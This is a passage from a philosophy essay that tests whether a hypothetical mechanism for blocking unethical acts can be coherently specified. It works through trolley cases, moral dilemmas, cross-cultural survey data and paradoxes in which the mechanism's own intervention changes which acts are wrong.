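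DeGrazia's list consists mostly of faults in people's motives and understanding, whereas an override mechanism has to judge acts. A designer could still adapt the idea by blocking an act only if it is wrong under every reasonable theory. If one of those theories is true, this device never blocks a permissible act. But it lets through acts that are wrong under the true theory and permissible under another reasonable one.

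People who agree that an act should be blocked may find it harder to agree on the fallback. Suppose a woman promised her dying father that she would give his savings to his yacht club. Under one theory she must keep the promise, under another she must give the money to famine relief, and under both she must not keep it for herself. If she tries to keep it, stopping her is justified under both theories. But the mechanism cannot then give the money away without doing something wrong under one of them. If it does nothing further, the savings stay in the bank, which may be wrong under both.

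John Harris had asked how anyone would regulate or challenge the God Machine. Persson and Savulescu reply that a democratically elected assembly could review it regularly. Some types of act, such as killing or torturing innocent people without their consent, would be on a permanent blacklist. Others would be on a permanent whitelist, and the machine could never block them. The assembly would decide which of the remaining types to block, and the case for blocking one would grow stronger if people started committing it often.

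This is a workable way to settle undecided cases, because an assembly can vote for a thirty-day limit on loans. But the machine would then enforce the assembly's decisions, which can differ from the moral verdicts. Suppose littering is a borderline case. If more people start littering, the assembly may have good reason to have the machine block it, even if each act is no more wrong than before. The lists also classify types of act, and a particularist will expect any type to include exceptions. Exceptions are less of a worry for torture than for most types, although someone still has to decide who counts as innocent.

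Because the lists are permanent, the machine would also intervene if members of the assembly were about to move something off either one. Persson and Savulescu defend this limit on democracy by pointing out that democracies make mistakes, such as Hitler's rise to power in 1933. But the people who write the lists can make mistakes too, and nobody could then correct them. Suppose the assembly wanted to allow pilots to shoot down a hijacked airliner that was about to hit a full stadium. The passengers are innocent and have not consented, so killing them is on the black list. Moral theories differ on whether it would be wrong, but the machine would not let the assembly vote to permit it.

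## What should the mechanism do in trolley-style cases?

Shooting down the hijacked airliner would kill some people to save many more. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about simpler cases of this kind, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone does something that kills one. These cases test the override mechanism well because they leave little room for vagueness or missing evidence. The agent knows the outcome of each option and usually has only two, one of which is to do nothing.

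### Switch and Footbridge

The original trolley case, in Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), involves a runaway tram. The driver cannot stop it but can choose which of two narrow tracks it takes. He will hit five workmen if he stays on course and one if he switches. Foot compared him with a judge who can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. She thought we would say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, although most of us would be appalled if the judge framed someone.

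In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) described a case, now usually called Switch, in which a passer-by has to decide what to do because the trolley's brakes have failed and its driver has fainted. The passer-by can throw a switch that sends the trolley down a side track, where it will kill one workman instead of five. Thomson thought he may throw it, though morality does not require him to.

In Footbridge, someone is standing on a bridge over the track beside a very large man. The only way to save the five is to push the man in front of the trolley, which will kill him but stop the trolley. In *The Trolley Problem*, a later essay collection with the same title as Thomson's article, Lillehammer traces this case to a paper Thomson published in 1976. Everybody Thomson asked said that pushing the man would be wrong.

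The numbers are the same in both cases, so Thomson looked for the difference in how the agent saves the five. The passer-by takes something that will kill people anyway and makes it kill fewer of them. He does this just by turning a trolley, and if it somehow missed the workman, the workman would have nothing to complain about. Pushing someone off a bridge infringes his rights even if he lands unhurt. Wobbling the handrail he is leaning on would be no better, because that saves the five only if it topples him. A mechanism that enforced this explanation would have to examine the agent's means as well as count the deaths.

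In a 2008 article, *Turning the Trolley*, Thomson changed her mind about Switch. She adds a third option, in which the passer-by can send the trolley down a track where he is standing. She thinks he may decline, since morality does not require him to die for strangers. But if he wants to do a good deed and could bear the sacrifice himself, she thinks he may not impose it on someone else. She concludes that if he is unwilling to die, he must let the five die. Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, and Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, both set out this argument and reject it.

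Thomson then removes the third option, so the bystander can no longer sacrifice himself. If he would not have done so when he could, she says, he cannot "decently regard himself as entitled" to sacrifice the workman. If he would have, the workman still has not agreed to die. She concludes that he must leave the switch alone in both cases.

Shaver replies that what someone can decently think he is entitled to do depends on his character and does not settle what he may do. Someone too selfish to accept a blackened toenail to save five people should still blacken another person's toenail if that would save them. Kamm adds that we may sometimes impose harms that nobody has to volunteer for. She thinks you may put a shield around the five, knowing that the trolley will bounce off it and kill someone else, even if you would not do so if the trolley would bounce towards you instead.

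The common view, which Thomson held in 1985, is that the passer-by may turn the trolley but need not, and that nobody may push the man.

| What the agent attempts | Act consequentialism | The common view | Thomson in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch: turn the trolley | Does nothing | Does nothing | Stops the agent |
| Switch: stand by | Makes the agent turn it | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Footbridge: push the man | Does nothing | Stops the agent | Stops the agent |
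| Footbridge: stand by | Makes the agent push | Does nothing | Does nothing |

Each column describes a coherent device, because each leaves the agent at least one permissible option in both cases. One could add other columns. Helen Frowe argues that the passer-by must turn the trolley, because people have a duty to prevent harm when they can do so without violating anyone's rights or bearing an unreasonable cost. Lillehammer reports that Peter Graham finds that premise implausible. A mechanism built on Frowe's view would make the passer-by throw the switch.

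Foot's driver case shows how much information about the agent the mechanism needs. Thomson still thought in 2008 that the driver must turn the trolley, because otherwise he kills five people, whereas the passer-by only lets them die. A mechanism that enforced her later view would therefore make the driver turn the trolley and stop the passer-by from turning it, even if the tracks and the people on them were the same. Kamm describes an intermediate case, in which the driver has been thrown from the trolley and lands next to a switch. If he does nothing, he will have killed the five, since he set the trolley going, but at this moment he would only be letting them die. Kamm thinks he may throw the switch. A designer who follows Thomson has to decide whether the thrown driver still counts as the driver.

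The three-option case shows a gap in the specification. On Thomson's later view, the passer-by may sacrifice himself but not the workman. If he tries to send the trolley towards the workman, a replacing version of the mechanism could make him send it towards himself. This would satisfy both conditions, since sacrificing himself is permissible, but it would force him to make a morally optional sacrifice. A designer could rule this out by specifying that the fallback never require a greater sacrifice from the agent than morality does.

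Kamm also thinks that the workman on the side track may send the trolley back if he can, even though the passer-by was permitted to turn it towards him. If she is right, both attempts are permissible, but they cannot both succeed. The non-interference condition must therefore mean that the mechanism leaves permissible attempts alone, not that they all succeed.

### How people answer

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, examined how common the common view is. They collected answers from 70,000 people in 42 countries through the Moral Machine, a website they had designed mainly to study the ethics of self-driving cars. Between June 2017 and March 2019, visitors responded to three cases in random order and in any of ten languages. At least 200 people from each country answered all three. The cases were Switch, Footbridge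 and Loop. In Loop, the side track curves back towards the five, so turning the trolley saves them only because it hits the one man and stops.

On average across countries, 81 per cent chose to sacrifice one person in Switch, 72 per cent in Loop and 51 per cent in Footbridge. The order was the same in every country. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a separate study by Bago and colleagues also found more support for the sacrifice in Switch than in Footbridge in all 45 countries it covered.

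Countries differed much more in how willing people were to sacrifice someone than in how they ranked the cases. People in China and Japan, for instance, were much less willing than Americans. Awad and colleagues found that willingness rose with "relational mobility", how easily people in a society can form new relationships. The correlation was 0.67 for Switch and 0.64 for Footbridge. Their explanation is that endorsing the sacrifice makes a person seem less trustworthy, which is a bigger problem where friends are hard to replace. They note that this pressure might change people's moral views or only what they are prepared to say.

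The sample also makes the 51 per cent for Footbridge hard to interpret. People chose to take part, and of the roughly 20,000 who gave details about themselves, 75 per cent were men, 75 per cent were under 32 and 73 per cent had been to college. The figure is therefore poor evidence that half the world would approve of the push, though it suggests that opposition is less universal than Thomson found among the people she asked.

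Participants read the question "What should the man in blue do?" and picked one of two pictures, so they had no way to say that he may turn the trolley but need not. The 81 per cent in Switch probably includes both people who think turning is required and people who think it is merely the better of two permissible options. This is another problem for a designer using these numbers, because the mechanism compels the passer-by to turn the trolley if turning is required but leaves him alone if both options are permissible.

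People's answers to sacrificial dilemmas depend on what they are asked. Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, asked English and Chinese participants how likely they would be to act and how many people out of 100 would find the act morally acceptable. In both groups, the estimated acceptance was higher than how likely participants said they were to act. Earlier studies, which asked what participants personally found acceptable, found the opposite. In one, 85 per cent said they would act but only 65 per cent considered it permissible. The designer of an override mechanism needs to know what is permissible, and a poll would at best show what people believe is permissible.

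### Standing by is also an option

Freezing the agent is not a safe default when the designer cannot decide which column is right, because a frozen passer-by is standing by, and standing by can be wrong. Under act consequentialism, standing by is wrong in both cases. If the passer-by tries to stand by and the mechanism freezes him, he still does what he attempted.

Freezing the driver in Foot's version of the case is worse. Thomson says that his driving the trolley into the five would consist in "just sitting there, doing nothing!" On her view, a driver who sits still kills five people, so a mechanism that froze him as he reached for the controls would make him kill them.

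In a plainer case, a man walks past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Nobody else is near, and he could pull her out and get nothing worse than wet trousers. Almost everyone would agree that it is wrong to walk on. Saving her is then his only permissible option, so the blocking condition requires the mechanism to make him do it. If the mechanism only stopped him from walking away, he would stand at the edge while she drowned. It has to move him into the water and control his limbs until she is safe, which goes beyond the usual sense of "blocking" as holding someone back.

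The mechanism also has to recognise that the man is attempting to leave the child there. If he hasn't noticed her, he doesn't intend to leave her, so on Yaffe's account he isn't attempting anything wrong. The mechanism would let him walk past and the child would die, even though the blocking condition would be satisfied. If he has seen her and is bending down, he may be taking off his shoes to go in or pretending to tie a lace. One solution is for the mechanism to wait until the last moment he could save her, since until then he can still do what he ought to do. The same rule would work at the switch, where the passer-by hasn't definitely failed to act until it is too late to turn the trolley.

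A designer might prefer to ignore omissions and block only actions. This would make the device less intrusive, but it requires a distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Foot describes two kinds of allowing. In the first, someone could stop a sequence of events already under way but does not, as when he leaves a tap dripping. In the second, someone removes an obstacle that was holding events back, as when he pulls out a plug and lets the water run. The man at the pond allows the child to drown in the first way.

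Foot thought that our duty not to injure people, which she called a negative duty, is stricter than our duty to help them, which she called a positive one. She used this to explain how the driver differs from the judge. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as possible, while the judge would have to injure one man to help five others. She thought there was surely something wrong with us for letting people in poor countries starve, as most of us do, but she considered it nonsense to say that this was no different from sending them poisoned food. Fiona Woollard, in Lillehammer's collection, defends a related view, that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, other things being equal.

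Harm that someone merely allows is easier to justify than harm they do, but it can still be unjustified. Foot observes that a man may murder his child by starvation as well as by poison, and a mechanism that ignored everything people merely allow might not stop him. A mechanism that ignored people who keep still would also fail, because it would exempt the trolley driver who keeps still. Foot also notes that an actor who fails to turn up for a performance spoils it, rather than merely allowing it to be spoiled. A mechanism that covers only what people do, and not what they allow, can still be coherent if the designer draws the line carefully, but it will not block every wrong.

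### Can every option be wrong?

The mechanism can compel a rescue because at least one permissible option remains. But some moral theories may leave none. For example, a theory might absolutely forbid killing and absolutely require saving lives whenever one can. Under that theory, the passer-by in Switch does wrong whether he turns the trolley or stands by. This is a strict moral dilemma, in which P(s), the set of permissible options, is empty.

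The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in 1980 that such a theory need not contradict itself, using a simple card game. Two players each turn over a card. One rule is that black beats red, and another is that high beats low. The rules conflict when a red king meets a black two. She counted them as consistent anyway, because the players could get through a whole game without such a pair coming up. Similarly, she held that moral rules are consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey them all. This may show that the theory is consistent, but the mechanism still has to do something when the rules conflict.

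*Why Unavoidable Moral Wrongdoing Is Impossible* (Lane, 2025) discusses the best-known example, a scene from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A Nazi guard makes Sophie choose which of her two children will live. If she refuses, both will die. Choosing seems better than refusing, yet deep distress afterwards seems not only understandable but appropriate, as though she has failed one of her children. Bernard Williams called what is left over in such cases a moral remainder. The obligation a person did not act on does not simply go away, even if she did the best she could.

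But Sophie's distress does not prove that she did wrong. Lane attributes such feelings to what the philosopher Susan Wolf calls the "nameless virtue", roughly a readiness to take responsibility for what we cause even when we are not at fault. Thomson suggested another explanation in 1985, that the passer-by who turns the trolley may wrong the workman, because the rescue takes the life of a man who never volunteered for it. She still thought at the time that turning the trolley was permissible, and she added that many of Williams's and Marcus's examples call for the same treatment. On this account, Sophie wrongs the child she gives up but does not act wrongly. The mechanism has to ignore wrongs of this kind, or it would block permissible acts.

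The main argument against strict dilemmas relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can", which means that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Suppose all three of Sophie's options are wrong. The argument then goes as follows:

1. She ought not to save only her son, she ought not to save only her daughter, and she ought not to refuse.
2. So she ought to avoid all three.
3. If she ought to avoid all three, she can.
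4. She cannot, because she has no fourth option.

These claims lead to a contradiction, so anyone who accepts the reasoning must deny that all three options are wrong. Lane assumes that an agent always has a permissible option. An agent who has to choose between A and B ought to do A, ought to do B, or ought to do either one, no matter which. On this view, Sophie ought to save one of her children and may save either, so P(s) has two members and the mechanism only needs to prevent her from refusing to choose.

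A defender of strict dilemmas can reject either the second step or the third. Williams rejected the inference in the second, holding that a person can have each of several duties without having a duty to fulfil them all together. Lisa Tessman rejects the third in *Solace for Unwitting and Unwilling Wrongdoers* (The Philosophers' Magazine). She thinks people construct moral requirements out of what they care about, which can need more than they can give. When they can't meet a requirement, they may be released from it if the loss is bearable or some other good makes up for it, but it still binds them if the loss is grave and irreparable.

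Tessman's view is a somewhat plausible account of how such situations feel, but the argument from "ought implies can" is still strong. A moral requirement is supposed to guide choice, and telling Sophie to avoid every option gives her no guidance. Her feelings also have other explanations. The case against strict dilemmas seems better, but not by enough for a designer to assume that they never happen.

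If Tessman is right, such cases may not even be rare. Her examples include parents who can afford treatment for only one of two chronically ill children, and an aid worker who has handed out everything he has while dozens of people still wait in line. She believes he can remain responsible for meeting needs that nobody could meet.

If even one strict dilemma exists, no function M can satisfy both conditions everywhere, even with greater foresight or faster hardware, because M would have no permissible action to substitute for whatever Sophie attempts.

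The obvious repair is to allow the least wrong option. Let L(s) be the set of options for which there is no less wrong alternative, and suppose M uses L(s) whenever P(s) is empty. M then always has something to return if the agent has a finite number of options and the relation "less wrong than" has no cycles. If we start with any option and keep moving to a less wrong one, we can never return to an option we have left, so we must eventually reach a member of L(s).

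The rule even works when some options cannot be compared. Lane mentions Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who felt he ought both to join the French Resistance and to stay with his mother, who had already lost one son. If both choices are wrong and neither is less wrong than the other, L(s) contains both and the mechanism lets him decide.

Sophie's case is harder. L(s) presumably contains saving her son and saving her daughter, but not refusing to choose. If she picks a child, the mechanism does nothing. If she refuses, it has to select one of the children and make her pick that one. By assumption, picking either child is wrong, so a device meant to stop people from acting unethically would force a mother to do something unethical to prevent something worse.

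A designer who finds this intolerable could have the mechanism do nothing whenever P(s) is empty. Sophie would then be free to refuse, and both children would die. Both rules give a definite answer in every case, but they replace the original blocking condition with a weaker one, that no wrong attempt succeeds if the agent has a permissible alternative. The loss is small if dilemmas like Sophie's are rare, but much larger if aid workers face dilemmas every day.

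People who deny that strict dilemmas exist will say this repair is unnecessary, because if saving one child is the least wrong thing Sophie can do, then she ought to do it, and it was permissible all along.

### If the mechanism stops the push

On the common view of Footbridge, pushing the man is wrong and standing by is permissible, so the case is not a dilemma. The mechanism stops the push, but five people then die who would otherwise have lived.

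Andreas Mogensen discusses cases like this in *Should We Prevent Optimific Wrongs?* (2016). An optimific act has the best outcome available, and on the common view the push is both optimific and wrong. Mogensen defends an argument that we may let other people commit such wrongs.

Suppose a woman on the bridge sees a stranger about to push the man and is close enough to stop it. Intervening would save the man but leave the five to die. The constraint against killing doesn't require her to intervene, because she kills nobody by doing nothing. That leaves her reasons to protect people from harm, and these favour the five. Those who distinguish doing from allowing usually accept that we may let one person die to save more. Foot's example is a doctor who withholds a scarce drug from a patient who needs the whole supply, because five others can each survive on a fifth of it.

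Mogensen says that to resist the argument, we would have to accept that there is always some reason to prevent a wrong action besides the reasons to prevent harm to its victims. He thinks it would be a mistake to value preventing wrongdoing in this way.

To justify grabbing the stranger's arm, the extra reason would also have to outweigh a net loss of four lives. A reason that strong should matter in other cases too. Suppose a lifeguard can rescue either one swimmer from a man who is trying to drown him or five swimmers from a dangerous current. If preventing a murder outweighed a net loss of four lives, she might have to leave the five, which few people would want her to do.

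Yet Mogensen's conclusion is hard to accept in other cases. If a hospital porter found a surgeon about to kill a healthy patient for organs that would save five others, most people would expect him to shout for help. They would be shocked if he let the surgeon continue because more people would be saved. Either there is a special reason to prevent wrongs like this, or letting the surgeon continue is objectionable for some other reason.

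Another of Foot's examples suggests what that might be. Someone is about to give food to a beggar but decides to let him starve because researchers need bodies. He only allows the beggar to die, but Foot thinks we are inclined to say he violates a negative duty, because he aims at the death. The woman on the bridge may be doing something similar if she leaves the stranger alone because she wants the man's body to stop the trolley. This objection, which is close to the doctrine of double effect, makes the answer depend on her reasons. It would not apply if she held back only because she could not bring herself to cause five deaths.

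Kamm's Doctrine of Productive Purity suggests a different reply. Lillehammer describes it as the idea that goods brought about improperly are not morally justified. If saving the five by pushing the man is improper, perhaps their survival cannot justify letting the push go ahead. But one could accept the doctrine for people who bring about the good themselves and still doubt that it applies to a woman who merely doesn't stop the push.

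The mechanism may also be doing more than allowing the five to die. Someone who holds a lifeguard back from a drowning swimmer does more than let the swimmer drown, even though the water does the killing. A mechanism that stops the push likewise holds back the only person about to save the five. The comparison is imperfect, because the lifeguard has every right to attempt the rescue and the would-be pusher does not. But if it holds at all, the people who build and run the mechanism need to justify the five deaths with more than the fact that the trolley was coming anyway.

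None of this makes the blocking condition incoherent. An act can be wrong without anyone having a duty to stop it, and the condition specifies only which attempts must fail. A conflict would arise if stopping the push were itself wrong and the mechanism had a human operator. Suppose a guard freezes people by pressing a button, and the mechanism applies to the guard as well. Both the push and the guard's attempt to stop it would have to fail, so there would have to be some other, permissible way of stopping the push. Mogensen concludes only that we may let the push happen, which does not make stopping it wrong. An automatic device would avoid the conflict at the moment of the push, since it has no operator, but whoever switched it on would have known that it might one day save one person and let five die.

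## Can the mechanism's presence change which acts are unethical?

The override mechanism changes what people's attempts lead to, and on many moral theories an act's consequences affect whether it is wrong. The argument that a suitable function M exists relied on the assumption that a theory's verdicts about which options are permissible don't depend on what the mechanism does. If they do, there may be no such function.

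### Wrong only if it does harm

A man on a motorway bridge is about to drop a brick into the traffic. Suppose that dropping it is wrong if and only if it actually hurts someone, and that it will hurt someone unless the mechanism steps in. The following argument is a reconstruction:

1. The mechanism blocks the drop if and only if the drop is wrong.
2. The drop is wrong if and only if it hurts someone.
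3. It hurts someone if and only if the mechanism does not block it.
4. Therefore, the mechanism blocks the drop if and only if it does not block it.

No device can satisfy both conditions in this case. If it blocks the drop, nobody gets hurt, so the drop was permissible and the device has violated the non-interference condition. If it lets the brick fall, someone gets hurt and the device has violated the blocking condition.

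Hick (1963), in *The Problem of Evil*, came close to this argument. He imagines a paradise in which a murderer's knife turns to paper and a robbed bank's safe fills up again. He says that if wrong action requires harming someone, nobody there could do wrong. This result is odd but consistent, because the paradise protects people from all harm, so even a climber who slips floats gently to the ground. The override mechanism protects people only from wrong acts, so if blocking an act stops it from being wrong, the act no longer meets the condition for being blocked.

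The trouble comes from one particular way in which an act's status can depend on the mechanism:

| Status if the mechanism lets the act through | Status if the mechanism blocks it | What the mechanism can consistently do |
|---|---|---|
| Permissible | Permissible | Let it through |
| Wrong | Wrong | Block it |
| Permissible | Wrong | Either |
| Wrong | Permissible | Neither |

The brick belongs in the last row. An example for the third row is a surgeon whose operation will cure her patient if she finishes it but injure him if the mechanism freezes her after the first incision. By the same harm-only standard, freezing her makes her act wrong, so the mechanism would meet its conditions whether it froze her or left her alone.

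Both mixed rows violate normative invariance, the principle that an act's moral status does not depend on whether anyone performs it. *Damned If You Do; Damned If You Don't!* (2008) offers five counterexamples and concludes that the principle is false. Bykvist (2007), in *Violations of Normative Invariance*, argues that this kind of dependence is not paradoxical in itself. The table partly supports him, since the mechanism has too many answers in the surgeon's case and has none only in the brick case.

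### Judging the act as if it went through

We can fix this by judging an act by what would happen if the mechanism let it through. The brick would then go through somebody's windscreen. That is true whether or not the mechanism steps in, so dropping the brick is wrong, and blocking it doesn't change that. The surgeon's operation is permissible by the same test. Consequentialists already think in roughly this way. Gustafsson (2019) explains in *Is Objective Act Consequentialism Satisfiable?* that, on the objective version of their theory, the outcome that matters is what would happen if the agent performed the act.

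The question has to be what would happen if the man let go of the brick and the mechanism stayed idle. If we asked only what would happen if he tried to drop it, the answer would be that the mechanism would stop him. David Lewis mentions a similar puzzle, due to C. B. Martin, about something soluble that would cease to be soluble the instant anyone put it into a solvent. It would never dissolve, so "soluble" can't mean "would dissolve if put into a solvent".

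The list of options, O(s), also has to contain whatever the agent could do if the mechanism did not intervene. Persson and Savulescu say that the God Machine goes further than the law, because people can break laws but the machine removes even the ability to commit grave wrongs. If O(s) contained only what the agent is able to do with the machine in place, murder would not be an option, so there would be no wrong option for the machine to block.

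The fallback is different because the mechanism will actually impose it. Gustafsson imagines a selfish person choosing between investment banking and voluntary work. If she chose banking, she would keep her money and the outcome would be worth 1. If she chose voluntary work, the outcome would be worth 2, partly because she would have to be less selfish to choose it. But if she were less selfish, she would do more good by becoming a banker and giving her money away, which would be worth 3. So each career would be wrong if she chose it.

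Gustafsson takes this to be a problem for objective act consequentialism. A mechanism can handle the case by treating the selfish woman and the generous one as in different situations, and overruling both. However, forcing the selfish woman to volunteer would not make her generous. If she turned up late and was rude to everyone, the result might be worth less than 1, and the mechanism would have made things worse. The designer should therefore judge the act she attempts by what would happen if the mechanism left her alone, and the fallback by what would happen if the mechanism forced it on her.

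### If the agent knows nobody will get hurt

On the evidence-relative view, whether an act is wrong depends on what the agent has reason to expect. This seems to avoid the contradiction as long as the man on the bridge has good reason to expect a crash, which he may not have if he knows about the mechanism.

Suppose the crash would do 10,000 units of harm and he gets a thrill worth 1 unit just from trying to cause it. The expected harm is 10,000 times the probability, on his evidence, that the mechanism will fail to stop him. If he thinks it fails once in a thousand attempts, the expected harm is 10, and trying is wrong. If he thinks it fails once in a million, the expected harm is 0.01, less than the value of the thrill. Trying is then permissible, so the mechanism has to let the brick fall.

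If he also knows how the mechanism classifies acts, he cannot settle on any value of p. If he expects it to block his attempt, the attempt is permissible, so the mechanism won't block it. But if he expects the mechanism to allow it, trying is wrong and he will be stopped.

The same repair works here. If the mechanism leaves out the man's evidence about its own intervention, the expected harm is 10,000 and the drop is plainly wrong. It should still take other safeguards into account. If the man knew that a strong net hung under the bridge, dropping a brick into it might be harmless fun. Taking the net into account isn't circular, because the net catches every brick, whether or not dropping it was wrong.

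One can also deny that wrongness requires harm or the risk of it. David Lewis takes it as common ground that someone who tries to hurt another person and fails can still have done evil, even though there is no victim. On this view, the man does wrong by trying to cause a crash, even if he is bound to fail. The brick case then moves from the last row of the table to the second.

This question also matters to the dispute over Boër's proposal that God could let people choose badly but prevent the harm. In *Is the Free Will Defence Irrelevant?* (1982), Dilley calls this the "Boër reform" and says its central premise is that God does not intrude on our free will by making us fail, as long as we were free to try. Coughlan had already replied to Boër in *Moral evil without consequences?* (1979). In *In Defence of Free Will Theodicy* (1987), he argues that a dilemma defeats the case for calling the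 free-will defence irrelevant.

The following dilemma is a reconstruction and may differ from Coughlan's. If people don't know that God will prevent the harm, they will still try to kill one another, and their attempts are moral evils. This conflicts with Boër's claim, as Dilley reports it, that free will need not have led to any moral evil. If people do know, perhaps they cannot seriously try to kill one another, and then they lack the freedom that the central premise requires.

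The first half succeeds against Boër's claim that the free-will defence is irrelevant. David Lewis notes that Boër suggests treating the harm that evil does as part of the problem of natural evil, alongside earthquakes and floods. But a theist still needs to explain why God permits the attempts themselves. This is not a problem for the override mechanism, which can block the attempts too. The second half depends on whether people can try to do something they know they will not be allowed to finish.

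### Can you intend what the machine will prevent?

In *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*, Young (2020) questions whether the God Machine is intelligible, given established views about how beliefs, desires, intentions and intentional actions are related. He treats an intention to kill as a step between a desire and the resulting behaviour, and assumes that people know the machine exists.

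One worry is that removing only the intention would leave the man still wanting to kill and believing he could, which would make it hard to explain his restraint by anything he wants. This problem need not arise in the 2012 story, because the machine can also alter beliefs and desires, and the would-be murderer feels revulsion. It is harder to explain how he came to intend the murder if he knew that the machine would never let him commit it.

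*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a good test. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting damage. A brain scanner will check for the intention, and if you have it, the money will be in your account by 10 a.m., hours before you are due to drink. You are then free to change your mind. The contract rules out tricks such as hiring a hypnotist, or a hitman to kill you if you don't drink.

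The money is harder to get than it looks, because you know that by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink the toxin. If you plan to change your mind, you don't now intend to drink it, even if you keep telling yourself that you will. Kavka concludes that our reasons for action constrain our intentions, much as our evidence constrains our beliefs.

Some philosophers think you can form the intention, because if it is rational to intend to drink the toxin, it is also rational to drink it. Levy calls this the Rationalist Solution in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, and finds that two arguments for it fail. Semerani (2025), in *Intentions, action, and reasons*, discusses another explanation of why you can't form the intention. On this explanation, the money is a reason for being in a certain state of mind, not for drinking, and perhaps reasons of that kind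 are not real reasons for an intention.

A would-be murderer has no such problem, because wanting his victim dead gives him a reason to kill. He expects to fail, but people often try things they expect to fail at, as when a prisoner tries a door that is almost certainly locked. He can intend to kill the man unless the machine stops him. His case is closer to the toxin case if the God Machine stops him by changing his mind, because he may then expect to abandon the plan, just as you expect not to drink the toxin. But he isn't planning to abandon it, and he would keep to it if he could.

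A would-be murderer who is completely certain that the machine will stop him may only be able to go through the motions, without intending to kill. If everyone were this certain, and nobody could form a murderous intention as a result, the machine would have nothing to block. It would still meet both conditions, so this part of Young's objection shows at most that a well-known God Machine would be idle.

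The toxin puzzle fits another case better. A man wants his wife to know about his gambling debts but can't bring himself to tell her. Because he wants her to know, he has no reason to lie. But he knows that a replacing mechanism would turn any attempted lie into the truth, so he has an excellent reason to intend to lie. If Kavka is right, that reason can't produce the intention. Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, asks whether a reason to intend can produce an intention in cases like this.

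The man might still say, "We don't owe anyone a penny," hoping the mechanism will correct him halfway through. If it checks only for an intention to deceive, it will let him finish, and his wife will believe him. If it checks what would happen if he finished, it will step in and get him to confess. Both designs are coherent.

### Trying each option to see what happens

People who don't know what is right could also use the mechanism to find out. Jill, the doctor with three drugs, knows that drug A will relieve her patient's skin complaint. She also knows that one of B and C will cure him and the other will kill him, but she doesn't know which is which. Suppose she knows that a stopping version of the mechanism is running and that it permits only the option that is in fact best. Her hand stops when she reaches for C or A, but not when she reaches for B, so she learns that B is the cure.

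If several options are permissible, she finds only one this way, because the first permissible attempt goes through and ends the test. The method also requires her to notice when the mechanism stops her. The God Machine would be useless for this purpose because people don't notice when it intervenes, so she would think she had changed her own mind about C.

Without the mechanism, Jill's evidence favoured A, with an expected value of 40. Now she can reach for B and, if her hand stops, give C instead. That plan has an expected value of 50. Even if the mechanism missed one lethal dose in ten, the figure would be

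0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × (−100)) = 42.5,

which is still better than 40. The evidence-relative view can therefore recommend a gamble that it would otherwise condemn. This is a change in the verdict, not a contradiction, because the device that makes the gamble safe goes by the facts about the drugs and not by Jill's evidence.

Is it still wrong for Jill to reach for C? Giving C would be wrong in the fact-relative sense, because it would kill the patient. But Jill plans to give it only if nothing stops her, and she relies on the mechanism to stop her if the drug would kill him. On Yaffe's account, she isn't attempting to kill anyone, because her intention doesn't commit her to the patient's death. A mechanism that responded only to intentions would therefore let her give him C, so this one has to respond to what the drug would do.

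Stopping her hand doesn't interfere with her permissible test, because she was testing whether it would stop and her plan allowed for that. Calling the act a test wouldn't excuse a man who shot at his neighbour to see whether murder was wrong, because he already knew it was.

An evidence-relative mechanism has the same circularity. Jill can safely reach for C only if the mechanism would stop a lethal dose, but if it counts safe attempts as permissible, it won't stop her. The repair is again to exclude the mechanism's own intervention from her evidence. The mechanism then blocks B and C, because each has an expected value of −25, and lets her give A, so Jill learns only what her evidence already supported.

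### Self-defence when no attack can succeed

A mechanism that applies to everybody also changes what people may do to protect themselves. Suppose a woman learns that her former husband will come to her house tonight and shoot her, and that she can save herself only by killing him this afternoon. Many people would accept that she may kill him. But if the mechanism is going to stop him tonight, she doesn't need to kill him to survive, so killing him is wrong and the mechanism must stop her as well. There is no contradiction, because his attack is wrong whatever the mechanism does to her, so a designer can judge his act first and then hers.

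The case does show that the repair needs a limit. If the mechanism were switched off altogether, he would shoot her tonight. Judging her act by that scenario, the mechanism would let her kill a man who could not have hurt her. It should therefore set aside only its intervention in the act it is judging, and take account of what it will do to everyone else.

Other duties would change in similar ways. A passer-by would no longer need to break up a fight to save someone from a murderer, and parents might need fewer precautions against strangers. In Hick's paradise, no one would need to be concerned for others in danger at all. The override mechanism doesn't go that far, because it doesn't prevent floods or stop a babysitter from accidentally falling asleep.

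Threats would change too. Young suggests that a victim who knew about the God Machine would have no reason to fear an attacker, and might feel more as if he were on a rollercoaster. He would still discover that someone he knew wanted to murder him, and Young thinks this might be a reason for the machine to act before any confrontation. If threats are wrong partly because they frighten people, an empty threat might be less wrong if nobody believed it, although it could still be cruel.

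In these examples, the designer can judge the acts in order, but that is impossible when the verdicts depend on one another. Suppose two gang leaders each plan to kill the other tonight, purely in self-defence. If the mechanism lets both attacks through, each man faces a real threat, and each attack may be justified. If it blocks both, neither man faces a threat, so neither attack is justified. Both policies are consistent, so the designer has to choose, and blocking both at least leaves both men alive.

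With three people, there may be no consistent policy. Suppose three buskers, Ana, Ben and Cal, stand at the corners of a courtyard, and all try to start playing at noon. Ana's loudspeaker points at Ben, Ben's at Cal and Cal's at Ana. Playing is wrong if and only if it drowns out the person the loudspeaker points at.

If the mechanism lets Ana play, it must silence Ben, because otherwise she would drown him out. It may silence Ben only if he would drown out Cal, so Cal must be playing. But then Cal drowns out Ana, so the mechanism should have silenced him. If it silences Ana instead, Ben must be playing, so Cal must be silent. But the mechanism may silence Cal only if Ana is playing, and she is not.

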